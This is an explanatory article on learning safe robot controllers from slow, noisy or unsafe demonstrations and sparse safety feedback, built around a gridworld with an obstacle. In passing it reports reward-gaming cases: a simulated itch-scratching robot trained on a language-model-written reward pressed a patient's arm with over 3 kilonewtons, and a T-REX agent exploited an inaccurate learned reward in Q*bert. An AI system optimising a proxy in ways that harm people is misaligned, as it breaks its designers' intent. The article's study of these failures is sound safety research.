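# Learning safe controllers from imperfect demonstrations and sparse cost feedback

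## The control problem and its two kinds of cost

A controller, called a policy in machine learning, is a rule that chooses a machine's action from its current state. A thermostat is a controller, and so is the software that guides a surgical robot's arm through a knot. An engineer can write the rule by hand for a simple machine, but usually has an algorithm learn it for a harder one, using recordings of somebody doing the job and a number that scores the result. In practice, the recordings often show slow, clumsy or partly unsafe work, and the score may arrive only once per run, as "task done" or "this run was unacceptable". Researchers in robotics and reinforcement learning study how to learn a good controller from such data, particularly one that stays within limits on what the machine may do.

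### A robot on a grid

A small example illustrates most of the vocabulary. A robot moves on a grid with columns 0 to 4 and rows 0 to 2. It starts at (0,0), with the column listed first, and has to reach the goal at (4,0). An obstacle at (2,0) lies on the straight line between them. The obstacle could be a laptop left on the floor, which the robot can physically drive over even though people don't want it to.

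The *state* is the robot's current cell, and an *action* is a move up, down, left or right. The *dynamics* are how the state changes after an action. Here they are trivial, since moving right from (0,0) always leads to (1,0). On a real arm, with friction and slack in the joints, the same command can move the arm to slightly different positions, so the dynamics become a probability distribution over next states. A *dynamics model* is a description of the dynamics that an engineer supplies or an algorithm fits to data.

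Each move costs 1, and the total over a run is the *task cost*, which measures how well or how fast the robot does the job. A *demonstration* is a recorded run of states and actions by a human or an existing controller. On this grid, the demonstrator goes up two rows, across, and back down, which takes 2 + 4 + 2 = 8 moves. Going up only one row would take 1 + 4 + 1 = 6 moves, so the demonstration is suboptimal, but only because it is slow.

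The rule "stay out of (2,0)" is a *constraint*. The *safety cost* is a separate count of breaches, which adds 1 for every move that takes the robot into (2,0) and 0 for every other move.

This field also relies heavily on the *cost-to-go*, or value function, which is the total task cost accumulated from a given state until the goal. It depends on which controller is used. From the start state, it is 8 under the demonstrator and 6 under the best safe controller.

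(A note on signs. Control engineers minimise cost, while people in reinforcement learning maximise reward. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, treat the two as the same thing multiplied by −1, so a move that costs 1 earns a reward of −1.)

### The trouble with dense costs

A constant cost of 1 per move gives a learner very little information. Every first move from (0,0) has the same cost, whether it is good or bad, and the difference appears only when the robot reaches the goal. The obvious fix is a dense cost, which varies in a way that gives useful information at each step. For example, an engineer might set the cost of each move to the robot's remaining distance to the goal after that move.

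This backfires on the grid. If distance is the number of moves left without the obstacle, the straight run over the laptop costs 3 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 6. The lowest-cost safe run costs 3 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 13, because stepping up a row takes the robot further from the goal. The unsafe run's lead grows from 2 under the flat charge to 7.

Experienced designers fall into the same kind of trap. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 expert practitioners and found that 92% had arrived at their latest reward function by trial and error. They then asked 30 experts to write rewards for a small gridworld in which a simulated creature should stay fed for as long as possible but can eat only when it is not thirsty. For 53% of the experts, the optimal behaviour under their rewards departed significantly from what they intended. This was partly because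 the experts mostly scored each state and action for how good it looked, whereas the algorithm adds up the scores over a whole run, so it can gain by collecting a small bonus for a useful intermediate step indefinitely.

This problem is more worrying in driving. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving and judged that 13 of them rewarded rules of thumb about how to drive, as well as the outcomes people care about. One reward function penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving over a lane when a pedestrian behaves erratically at the kerb, even though that is the right thing to do.

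Having a language model write the reward does not remove the difficulty. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a model writes reward code, trains a controller on it and revises the code. One resulting controller, for a simulated robot that scratches a patient's itch, scored well on the benchmark's own reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain. The paper also notes that shaped rewards are easy to optimise but easy to get wrong, while a signal that only marks task completion is closer to the designer's intent but hard to learn from. *RDA* (2026), which proposes one of these automated systems, attributes the difficulty to encoding several, often competing objectives in a single number.

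The engineer can instead write only a signal that is easy to get right, such as whether the robot reached the goal, and use a handful of demonstrations to supply the guidance that the signal lacks. The demonstrations need not be good. On the grid, even the eight-move detour shows the learner one way to reach the goal, so the learner doesn't have to find the goal by chance.

### Two signals called "sparse cost"

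Feedback is *sparse* when it is absent or uninformative at nearly every step. "Sparse cost" can refer to two different signals, which are easy to confuse because the literature uses "cost" in two ways. In much work on safe reinforcement learning, including *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), "reward" measures task performance and "cost" measures safety, but control engineers use "cost" for task performance.

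One signal marks task completion. *Safety Augmented Value Estimation from Demonstrations (SAVED)* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna et al., 2020) uses a cost that is 1 at every step outside the goal and 0 inside it. This is the same as the grid's cost per move, and minimising it means finishing in the shortest time. The method gets its safety information from a separate, user-supplied check of whether any given state satisfies the constraints, and from demonstrations that are inefficient but never violate those constraints.

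The other signal is a label that marks a safety breach. In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) assume that the task reward is known, such as travel time for a car, but the safety cost is not. An evaluator labels each stretch of driving, or each whole run, as safe or unsafe.

The table sets out what each signal records for three runs on the grid.

| Run | Reached the goal | Task cost (moves) | Safety cost |
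|---|---|---|---|
| Straight along row 0, over the obstacle | yes | 4 | 1 |
| Up one row, across, down | yes | 6 | 0 |
| The demonstration, by way of row 2 | yes | 8 | 0 |

All three runs get the same completion mark. The cost per move does distinguish them, but it ranks the unsafe run best. More data of this kind would not help, because removing the laptop would not change the completion mark or task cost of any possible run. No algorithm can therefore tell from task feedback alone whether the obstacle is there.

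The argument assumes that the robot can drive over the obstacle and carry on. If (2,0) held a concrete pillar, the straight run would never finish, and the missing completion mark would be a weak clue, since a run can also fail because the robot got lost or ran out of time. Many breaches that matter in practice don't stop the robot from doing its task, as when the robot pressed too hard on the patient's arm while still scratching the itch.

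A safety mark has the reverse blind spot. A robot that sits at (0,0) for ever has a perfect safety record.

### Constrained Markov decision processes

The two quantities can be combined by adding a fixed penalty for each breach, but the right penalty depends on the layout. On the grid, the straight run then costs 4 plus the penalty and the safe run costs 6. Driving over the laptop is optimal if the penalty is below 2, and the detour is optimal if it is above 2, so an engineer might choose 3. If the obstacle also covers (2,1), the shortest safe route is the demonstrator's, at 8 moves. The straight run costs 4 + 3 = 7, so the robot goes back to driving over the laptop even though the safety requirement hasn't changed.

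Ray, Achiam and Amodei argue in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a designer cannot check before training which penalty will give the level of safety they want. A penalty that is too small leads to unsafe behaviour, and one that is too severe may prevent the learner from learning anything.

Published crash penalties have been far too small. Knox and colleagues used the reward functions from nine driving papers to compare crashing halfway to the destination with staying parked. Seven of the nine gave the crash the higher total. The researchers then calculated, for each function, the crash rate at which driving and staying parked score equally. None of these rates was lower than their rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver in the United States (one of the nine functions came from a racing game, where real-world standards hardly apply). A possible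 reason for keeping penalties small is that heavy ones teach an inexperienced controller to stay parked. Knox and colleagues reply that training can avoid this by starting with a better controller, or with a low penalty that rises to its true value.

The standard alternative keeps the two quantities apart. A *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP) consists of states, actions, dynamics, a distribution over starting states, a reward $r$, a safety cost $c$ and a budget $\kappa$. For runs of at most $H$ steps, *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the problem as

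$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{H} r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{H} c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le \kappa ,$$

where $\pi$ is the controller, $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, and $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over the runs that $\pi$ produces. In words: earn as much reward as possible while keeping the average safety cost of a run within the budget. A fine can still appear inside the algorithm, with a humbler role. In its plain-language account, OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the designer of a self-driving car picks an acceptable collision rate and the algorithm adjusts the fine until the car meets it. On the grid with a budget of zero, the fine would settle somewhere above 2 for the small obstacle and above 4 for the large one, and nobody would have to work out either number in advance.

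A limit on average safety cost can still allow unsafe actions. In the single-cell obstacle example with a budget of 0.1, the best controller moves right to (1,0), then drives over the laptop with probability 0.1 and detours with probability 0.9. Its average task cost is 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 6 = 5.8, which is lower than the safe controller's 6. Its average safety cost is exactly 0.1, so it satisfies the constraint even though it drives over the laptop in one run out of ten. In *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, Tomashevskiy (2026) objects to budgets because they limit how often unsafe events happen without preventing any particular unsafe action.

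The constraint can also be stricter. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven common ways to write it. A *chance constraint* requires that a condition hold with at least a stated probability, such as that at least 99% of runs never touch (2,0). The strictest versions set a limit that must hold at every step with probability 1. A budget on the expected number of unsafe steps also bounds the probability of having any, since that probability can never exceed the expected number. For example, a run in which the robot stays on the laptop for three steps adds three to the count of unsafe steps but only one to the count of unsafe runs.

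This all assumes that someone can write down $c$. Critics say that a CMDP merely moves the specification problem from the reward to the safety cost. In response, Ray and colleagues conjecture that people can teach a machine a safety cost from examples, just as they can a reward, and that the learned cost should transfer better between tasks, because "do not strike a human" applies whatever the robot is building.

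### Ways to obtain a controller

*Model predictive control* (MPC) plans as it goes. At each state the planner uses a dynamics model to simulate many short sequences of actions, discards those that break a constraint, picks the cheapest of the rest, executes only its first action, and then plans again from wherever the machine has ended up. Replanning keeps small model errors from piling up. The weakness is short sight, and a completion-only cost makes it acute. With a horizon of two moves, every plan from (0,0) costs 2, so the planner has no reason to choose one over another. Adding the cost-to-go at the end of each plan fixes this. A plan that ends at (1,1) has 4 moves left, for a total of 6; one that ends at (0,2) has 6 left, for a total of 8. The planner heads for (1,1). (Without the constraint it would head for (2,0), with 2 moves left and a total of 4.)

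*Behaviour cloning* uses supervised learning to copy demonstrated actions. The algorithm fits a controller that takes each recorded state as input and outputs the action the demonstrator took in that state. The algorithm uses neither kind of cost. A perfect clone of the grid demonstrator takes 8 moves on every run and always avoids hitting the laptop, though it has no representation of a laptop.

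*Reinforcement learning* improves a controller by trial and error: the learner tries actions, collects reward, and shifts towards whatever earned more in total. It can therefore outdo the demonstrator. It suits problems where, as Ray and colleagues put it, evaluating behaviour is easier than generating the best behaviour directly. However, the trials can cause harm. A robot that learns about (2,0) from its safety cost has to drive over the laptop at least once, and in a factory the obstacle may be a person.

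In *offline learning*, the learner gets a fixed set of recorded runs and cannot carry out such trials or ask anyone questions. Behaviour cloning works this way, and some reinforcement learning algorithms can too, if the recordings include rewards and safety costs. Offline training causes no damage, but a learner whose only recording is the eight-move demonstration cannot test the shortcut through (1,1) and has no record of what happens at (2,0).

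## What an imperfect demonstration shows

For all its gaps, the eight-move recording does establish that the robot can get from (0,0) to the goal without a breach. Other flawed recordings support different conclusions. A demonstration can be slow, noisy, incomplete in what it covers, failed or unsafe, and a learner that mistakes one of these faults for another will draw the wrong lesson. (One run can have several of them at once.)

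### Five kinds of imperfection

A *slow but safe* demonstration is the easiest to use. The eight-move run gives the learner a feasible route and eight transitions for a dynamics model. It also shows that the best safe controller needs at most 8 moves from (0,0), at most 6 from (0,2), and so on along the route. It doesn't show how much better the robot could do. The recording would look the same whether the demonstrator avoided row 0 because of the laptop or out of habit. A single success also proves less on a real arm, where the same command can have different results.

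In a *noisy* demonstration, some of the actions are accidents. Suppose the operator's thumb slips at (1,2), the robot drops to (1,1), and the operator brings it back up, for a total of 10 moves. The slip gives the learner a record of what "down" does at (1,2) and how to get back from (1,1). But the learner can't tell from a single recording which moves were accidents. With many recordings, it can treat the most common action in each state as the intended one, as long as the operator doesn't slip the same way every time.

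A demonstration with *incomplete coverage* may have no bad actions. Coverage is how much of the relevant range of states and actions appears in the data. The eight-move run visits 9 of the grid's 15 cells and tries only one action in each, so if somebody nudges the robot into (1,1), the learner has no example of what to do there. Skilled demonstrators can make this worse, because they rarely get into trouble and so rarely show how to get out of it. *SPRINQL* (Hoang, Mai and Varakantham, 2024) notes that expert recordings typically cover a small fraction of the possible states and actions, and that discarding poorer runs can lose information about the dynamics.

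A *failed* demonstration never reaches the goal, so it gives no upper bound on cost. Its transitions can still be used to train a dynamics model, and it can serve as a negative example if the learner can work out which steps caused the failure, which is the problem of *credit assignment*. Prabhakar and Billard (2021), in *Credit Assignment Safety Learning from Human Demonstrations*, address this problem using the overlap between failed and successful runs. They fit a function that should be positive in safe states and negative in dangerous ones. Every state in a failed run is initially labeled dangerous, but the fit can override that label for a penalty, and does so where safe runs pass through the same place. In a preliminary simulation with one round obstacle, the negative region matched the obstacle, even though the failed runs had all stopped at its edge. The function was also lower in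 an area that few safe runs had crossed.

The same thing would happen on the grid if (2,0) held a pillar and a failed run went through (0,0), (0,1), (1,1) and (1,0) before hitting it. The eight-move run shows that (0,0) and (0,1) are safe, but (1,1) and (1,0) would remain suspect even though both are harmless.

An *unsafe* demonstration finishes the task but breaks a limit on the way, like the straight run over the laptop. If somebody marks it as unsafe, a learner can use it as a negative example to infer a constraint. Without the mark, it is the most misleading recording because it looks like the best one. Its ceiling of 4 moves is correct only for the task without the constraint, since the safe task takes 6.

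### Why a clone takes eight moves

In its simplest form, behaviour cloning minimises a loss equal to the fraction of recorded steps at which the controller would have acted differently from the demonstrator. A controller that repeats the demonstration has a loss of 0. A controller that takes the shorter, six-move route has to turn right at (0,1), where the demonstrator went up. This counts as a copying error, so its loss is at least 1/8.

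The six-move route also passes through (1,1), (2,1) and (3,1), where there is no recorded action to match. Even a learner that reached one of these positions would have no basis for choosing right over down.

Guarantees for cloning have the same limit. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) bounds how far a clone falls short of its demonstrator, for any demonstrator, good or bad. A clone can do slightly better than a noisy demonstrator, because always choosing the demonstrator's most common action leaves out occasional mistakes, but it can't correct mistakes the demonstrator makes habitually.

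### How small copying errors compound

In practice, cloned controllers don't match their demonstrators perfectly. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the resulting loss in performance can grow with the square of the run's length.

The argument is short. Take runs of $H$ steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. Let $\epsilon_t$ be the probability that the clone would choose a different action from the demonstrator at step $t$ of the demonstrator's own runs, and let $\epsilon$ be the average of these probabilities. Until its first mistake, the clone visits exactly the states that the demonstrator would have visited, so the probability that the first mistake comes at step $t$ is at most $\epsilon_t$. After that, the clone may be somewhere that no recording covers. In the worst case it pays the full cost of 1 at every remaining step, and there are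 at most $H$ of those. If $J$ is the average total cost of a run, $\pi^*$ the demonstrator and $\hat\pi$ the clone, then

$$J(\hat\pi)-J(\pi^*)\ \le\ \sum_{t=1}^{H}\epsilon_t\,H\ =\ H^2\epsilon .$$

With an error rate of 1 in 10,000, the extra cost is at most 1 for a run of 100 steps and at most 100 for a run of 1,000 steps.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) notes that the bound is tight, since the extra cost does grow this fast in some problems. The bound holds for any cost between 0 and 1 per step, including a safety cost, so a clone of someone who never breaks a limit could break it up to $H^2\epsilon$ times per run on average. On the grid, a clone that wrongly turns right at (0,1) lands in (1,1), for which it has no example. If it then goes down and right, it drives over the laptop, which no demonstrator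 did.

Their remedy, DAgger, lets the clone drive while the expert labels every state it reaches with the action the expert would have taken there. The algorithm adds these labels to the data, retrains the clone and repeats. The error rate is now measured on the clone's own runs, and if the expert can recover from any single mistake at an extra cost of at most $u$, the bound falls to $uH\epsilon$. But DAgger needs an expert who stays available, so it can't be used in offline learning, and it lets a partly trained clone control the machine.

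DAgger also treats all disagreements with the expert as equally bad. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2014) illustrates the danger with a car near a cliff edge. Once the car has gone over, the expert steers straight ahead, which is very easy to copy, so a method that only counts agreement may learn to drive off the cliff. Even a crude estimate of cost-to-go could prevent this.

Later theory softens the quadratic bound in some settings. Foster and colleagues train the clone with the *logarithmic loss*, which charges it $\log(1/p)$ when it gives the recorded action a probability of $p$. Suppose that the demonstrator is deterministic, that there are $n$ recorded runs, and that the learner chooses from a finite set $\Pi$ of controllers that includes the demonstrator's. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

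$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\ \le\ 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where $J$ now measures average total reward and $R$ is the most that a run can earn. The length of the run does not appear. With 1,000 candidate controllers, 1,000 runs, $\delta=0.05$ and a reward of 1 for finishing, the clone finishes at most 8.5 percentage points less often than the demonstrator, whether a run lasts 10 steps or 10,000. If each step can earn up to 1, then $R=H$ and the gap grows in proportion to length, which is still better than the square.

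The proof uses the probability that the clone and the demonstrator disagree anywhere in a run, rather than an average over steps. This probability is the same on the clone's runs as on the demonstrator's, because both follow the same path until they first disagree, so the proof avoids the extra factor of $H$. The same argument applies to the probability of a breach-free run, where a shortfall of 8.5 points may be unacceptable.

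The result depends on the controller using the same parameters at every step, as most neural network controllers do, and on the demonstrator being deterministic. When the demonstrator acts partly at random, the gap shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$ instead of $1/n$, so halving it takes four times as many runs. The number of runs needed can then again grow with the square of the length.

### When actions are continuous

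These bounds depend only on whether the clone's action matches the demonstrated one. That makes sense for moves on a grid, but a clone will almost never reproduce a motor torque exactly, so for torques the size of the error matters.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that when actions are continuous, a clone's errors can grow exponentially with the length of the run. This can happen even if the demonstrator is smooth and deterministic and the machine is stable, meaning that the effects of a disturbance die away exponentially. For some such machines, any smooth, deterministic clone does exponentially worse in operation than on the recordings, whatever algorithm produced it. The proof uses two machines that the learner cannot tell apart using the recordings. Each machine's demonstrator keeps it stable but would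 destabilise the other. Doing nothing would be fine on both machines, but it would not imitate the demonstrator, and any clone that copies the recordings well destabilises one of the machines.

In a simulation of one of these hard systems, standard cloning drifted badly. Controllers that did nothing or acted at random ended up with smaller errors than every controller that learned from the demonstrations.

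This is a worst case, and not every machine behaves this way. Foster and colleagues cloned a controller for a simulated walking robot, which also has continuous actions, and found that the gap did not widen with longer runs once they had adjusted rewards for length.

One way to avoid the problem is *action chunking*, in which the controller commits to several actions before it looks at the state again. This reduced the error on the hard system, but it is unreliable if the machine is unstable by itself. For unstable machines, Simchowitz and colleagues show that no algorithm that learns only from ordinary expert recordings can rule out exponential growth in the error, but that plain cloning works if the recordings spread widely enough around the demonstrator's usual path.

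In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues obtain this spread by adding random noise to the demonstrator's actions during recording, so the data show how the demonstrator recovers. They prove that this prevents exponential growth in the clone's errors as long as the demonstrator can recover from small disturbances. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, enough noise improved the clone about as much as more elaborate methods that repeatedly consult the expert. On a simulated humanoid, DAgger, one of those methods, could fall short where simple noise worked reliably.

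So a deliberately noisy demonstration can be more useful than a flawless one, but it can also be riskier to record. A random downward push is harmless on row 2, but on the six-move route it could send the robot from (2,1) onto the laptop.

### Ranking demonstrations and extrapolating

None of these fixes gets the clone below eight moves. To do that, the learner needs some evidence about which behaviour is better. If the dynamics are known, it can find improvements by planning. Otherwise, the evidence can come from comparing demonstrations of different quality.

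*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function from demonstrations and then trains a controller to maximise it. The usual versions look for a reward under which the demonstrations are close to optimal, so a slow demonstrator leads to a slow controller. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, looked instead for a reward that explains why some demonstrations are better than others. Their method, T-REX, takes a ranked list of runs and trains a neural network to give each state a reward. If $\hat R(\tau)$ is the sum of these rewards over a run $\tau$, the predicted probability that run $\tau_j$ is better than run $\tau_i$ is

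$$P(\tau_i \prec \tau_j)=\frac{e^{\hat R(\tau_j)}}{e^{\hat R(\tau_i)}+e^{\hat R(\tau_j)}} .$$

Training raises this probability for every pair in which $\tau_j$ has the higher rank. A reinforcement learning algorithm then maximises the learned reward by trial and error. Suppose someone ranks three safe runs on the grid from best to worst, and they take 8, 10 and 12 moves. A reward of −1 per move fits this ranking and gives the 8-move run an 88% chance of being better than the 10-move run. It also gives a higher total reward to any run shorter than 8 moves.

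T-REX learned to play eight Atari games from 12 demonstrations per game by partly trained agents. It beat the best demonstration in seven games, scoring 221 against 32 in Breakout and 587 against 84 in Enduro. In the eighth, Hero, it scored 0 against 13,235. These figures are the best of three training runs, and the rankings of the demonstrations came from the true game scores, which an ordinary user would not have. When crowd workers ranked the demonstrations instead, they ordered 63% to 88% of pairs correctly, depending on the game, and T-REX still outperformed the demonstrator in five games.

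A high score did not always mean the learned reward was accurate. In Q\*bert, T-REX scored 32,346 against 800 even though its reward tracked the true score poorly. The agent had found a repeatable way to lure an enemy off the edge of the board, a strategy that appeared in none of the demonstrations. An unexpected strategy like this is welcome in a game, but a robot that invents new behaviour under an inaccurate reward is a safety problem.

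Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, removed the need for a human ranking. Their method, D-REX, clones the demonstrations, runs the clone with increasing amounts of random noise, and assumes that noisier runs are worse. It then passes the resulting ranking to T-REX. They also give a condition under which the final controller is certain to beat the demonstrator:

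$$J(\text{best})-J(\text{demonstrations})\ >\ \epsilon_{\Phi}+\frac{2\,\epsilon_{\max}}{1-\gamma}.$$

Here $\epsilon_{\Phi}$ measures how far the final controller's behaviour is from the best controller's, $\epsilon_{\max}$ is the largest error in the learned reward at any state, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\epsilon_{\max}=0.01$, the last term is 2, so the guarantee only covers demonstrators who fall more than 2 units of reward short of the best possible.

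The maximum in $\epsilon_{\max}$ is taken over all states, including those that no demonstration visits, and safety fails in those unvisited states. In the grid example, all three ranked runs are safe and differ only in speed. A reward of −1 per move fits the ranking perfectly, yet it gives a higher return to the straight run across the laptop. The ranking contains no information about (2,0), so more comparisons among safe runs would not help. The same can happen when risk rises gradually. If a robot carries tea at three speeds without spilling any, and its owner ranks the fastest run first, the learned reward may be highest at a speed that spills the tea. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) similarly criticises both methods for optimising a fixed learned reward that may be unreliable in states missing from the demonstrations.

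Another weakness of D-REX is that its ranking assumes adding noise makes behaviour steadily worse. *Imitating the Imperfect* argues that this assumption may not hold in more complex settings. The assumption fails on the grid if the original demonstration is the straight run. The noise-free clone enters the laptop's cell every time, while noisy versions sometimes miss it, so the automatic ranking favours entering it.

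### Weighting data of known quality

T-REX and D-REX need trial and error to turn the learned reward into a controller. Hoang and colleagues designed SPRINQL for offline learning from several sets of recordings ranked by quality, such as runs by experts, competent users and novices.

An obvious approach is to imitate all the sets and give the better ones more weight. But expert data are usually scarce, so estimates based on them are unreliable, and the far more numerous poor runs can dominate. SPRINQL therefore first learns a reference reward $\bar r$ by comparing runs from different levels, using the same formula as T-REX, plus a term that keeps rewards within a level similar. The weight $w_i$ of each level is its average reference reward divided by the sum of the averages. If the averages are 0.9, 0.45 and 0.15, for example, the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The main problem is then

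$$\max_{r}\min_{\pi}\ \sum_i w_i\,\mathbb{E}_{\rho_i}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]+\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log\pi]-\alpha\sum_i w_i\,\mathbb{E}_{\rho_i}\big[(r-\bar r)^2\big],$$

where $\rho_i$ is the distribution of states and actions at level $i$. The first two terms look for a reward that separates the recorded behaviour from the controller's, and the controller responds by becoming more like the recordings. The third discourages it from committing to one action without good reason. The last, whose strength is $\alpha$, keeps the reward close to $\bar r$, so that a large pile of mediocre data cannot pull it too far. In practice, the algorithm solves a more tractable version of this problem and deliberately keeps its value estimates low, because offline learners tend to overestimate actions that the data don't cover.

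In the main experiments, the training data for the simulated walking and running robots contained 25,000 recorded steps at the lowest level, 10,000 at the middle level and only 1,000 from the expert, or one full-length run. The arm tasks had 10,000, 5,000 and 100. On a scale where a random controller scores 0 and the expert about 100, SPRINQL averaged 67.7 over six tasks. The next best method, behaviour cloning with a weight for each level, averaged 15.4, and cloning the expert data alone averaged 2.7. This is a large improvement from poor data, but SPRINQL scored at most 83 on any task, below the expert.

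The experiments also ensured that SPRINQL's premise held, because the researchers produced the lower-quality runs by adding random noise to an expert's actions and so knew how good each set was. They acknowledge that SPRINQL still needs a lot of lower-quality data with well-identified levels. Human operators are harder to grade, and the same person may be excellent at one part of a job and careless at another. SPRINQL pulls rewards within a level together, so a careless step by a top-level operator gets much the same reference reward as a careful one. If a warehouse grades its drivers by deliveries per hour, the top level will include drivers who save time by driving over laptops, and their runs will get the most weight.

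## What a rare cost signal tells the learner

To catch the drivers who save time by driving over laptops, the warehouse needs someone to provide a safety signal. A score for every action would be the most useful, but people are rarely willing to give one. Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, note that a person asked to score each action of a self-driving car may refuse or take too long. Repeatedly asking users to rate an interface can also make them impatient and lower their ratings. Most learners therefore get feedback only once or a few times per run.

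### Four signals on the same three runs

A *completion mark* records whether the robot finished the task. *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback* (Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot that folds clothes. Writing a reward for each movement is hard, but anyone can check at the end whether the clothes are folded.

A *run label* is a single verdict, accept or reject, on the safety of a whole run.

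*Segment labels* and *prefix labels* mark parts of a run as safe or unsafe. A segment is any continuous stretch of the run, and Chirra and colleagues ask the evaluator to label it unsafe if it contains at least one unsafe state. A prefix runs from the start up to some step, so its label records whether a breach has happened by then.

With *stop feedback*, a supervisor halts the run at the first unsafe step, and the learner sees when that happened.

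The three runs on the grid show how much these signals differ. Suppose the learner doesn't know which cells are forbidden but assumes that the start and the goal are allowed. That leaves 13 cells, so there are 2¹³ = 8,192 possible sets of forbidden cells. Only (2,0) is actually forbidden. The robot first drives straight along row 0, then makes the six-move run through row 1, and then the eight-move run through row 2.

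| Signal | What the learner receives for the straight run | Sets of forbidden cells that still fit all three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Completion mark | "reached the goal" | 8,192 |
| Run label | "unsafe" | 7 |
| Prefix labels after moves 2 and 4 | "unsafe", "unsafe" | 6 |
| Labels on two-move segments | "unsafe", "safe" | 3 |
| Stop feedback | "stopped at move 2" | 2 |

The two accepted runs pass through every cell in rows 1 and 2, so those ten cells are safe. The rejected run leaves (1,0), (2,0) and (3,0) uncertain. At least one of them must be forbidden, which leaves seven possible combinations. Segment labels also show that (3,0) is safe, because the second half of the straight run is safe. Prefix labels cannot show this, since every prefix that ends after a breach counts as unsafe. A stop at move 2 shows that (1,0) is safe and (2,0) is forbidden, but the robot never reaches (3,0).

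### Counting the bits

Information theory measures this in bits. The answer to a yes-or-no question carries one bit if both answers are equally likely, and less if one of them is expected. If reviewers reject a fraction $p$ of runs, a run label carries on average

$$h(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. With $p=0.01$, this is about 0.08. About four-fifths of it comes from the rejections. An acceptance carries only 0.0145 bits because the learner expected it, while a rejection carries 6.6 bits but arrives once in a hundred runs.

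Picking out one step among 1,000 takes $\log_2 1000$, or about 10 bits. A hundred run labels carry about 8 bits in total, which is too few to locate a single breach in a single run.

Stop feedback gives the location of the first unsafe step. *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues, 2026) describes this feedback as a binary signal, but the labelling function it defines returns the index of that step. If the first unsafe step is equally likely to be any of 1,000 steps, a stopped run carries 16.6 bits, compared with 6.6 for a binary signal. The average over all runs rises by only 0.1 bits, from 0.08 to 0.18, because 99 runs in 100 still end without a stop.

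These figures assume a supervisor with perfect reactions. If the stop can come anywhere from 0 to 19 steps late, it narrows 1,000 possible steps to 20, and its timing gives about 5.6 bits instead of 10.

With prefix labels, the learner can reach the same precision by asking for more labels. In *TraCeS*, Low, Gong and Kumar (2026) assume that no later action can undo a breach, so the label can change from safe to unsafe only once in a run. If a run is safe up to step 20 and unsafe by step 40, the first breach came between steps 21 and 40. Asking next about the run up to step 30 halves that range. In a run of 1,000 steps that contains a breach, bisection finds the first unsafe step with 10 labels, whereas fixed checkpoints every 20 steps take 50 labels and still leave a range of 20 steps.

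Bisection requires the evaluator to judge whether anything has gone wrong so far, not only whether the present situation is safe. If a patient's blood pressure leaves the safe range at step 300 and returns at step 400, an evaluator judging only the situation at step 500 finds nothing wrong, and the search moves to the wrong half of the run.

Even then, the first unsafe prefix may not end with the worst action. Low and colleagues consider rules that make a run unacceptable once a running total, such as time spent out of lane, passes a limit. The label changes at the step that takes the total over the limit, though every earlier second out of lane contributed just as much.

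### Why a completion mark gives no direction at first

A completion mark has a different problem. Until a run succeeds, the learner has nothing to compare. Many reinforcement learning algorithms adjust a controller by following the gradient of its average total reward, which for a run $\tau$ with total reward $R(\tau)$ is

$$\nabla J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{H}\nabla\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\Big)\,R(\tau)\Big].$$

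The sum in brackets is the direction that makes the run's actions more likely, and $R(\tau)$ determines how far to move in that direction. These directions average to zero over the controller's own runs, so if every run fails with the same total, the average update is zero. Efroni and colleagues warn that the number of runs this approach needs can grow exponentially with their length when exploration is difficult.

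On the grid, a robot that picks every move at random can reach the goal by luck. It has a 1 in 256 chance of driving straight there in four moves, and a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting there in six without touching the laptop (four routes do this, each with a probability of 1 in 4,096). The robot is therefore four times as likely to find the shortest unsafe route as one of the shortest safe ones, and both earn the same completion mark.

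One successful demonstration removes the need to find the goal by luck. Counting back from the goal along the eight-move run shows how many moves remain from each cell on it, so a planner that looks two moves ahead now has something to aim for. Two moves up take it to (0,2), which is 6 moves from the goal. The other cells it could reach, (1,1) and (2,0), have no known route to the goal. A demonstration twice as long would still provide a route if it reached the goal.

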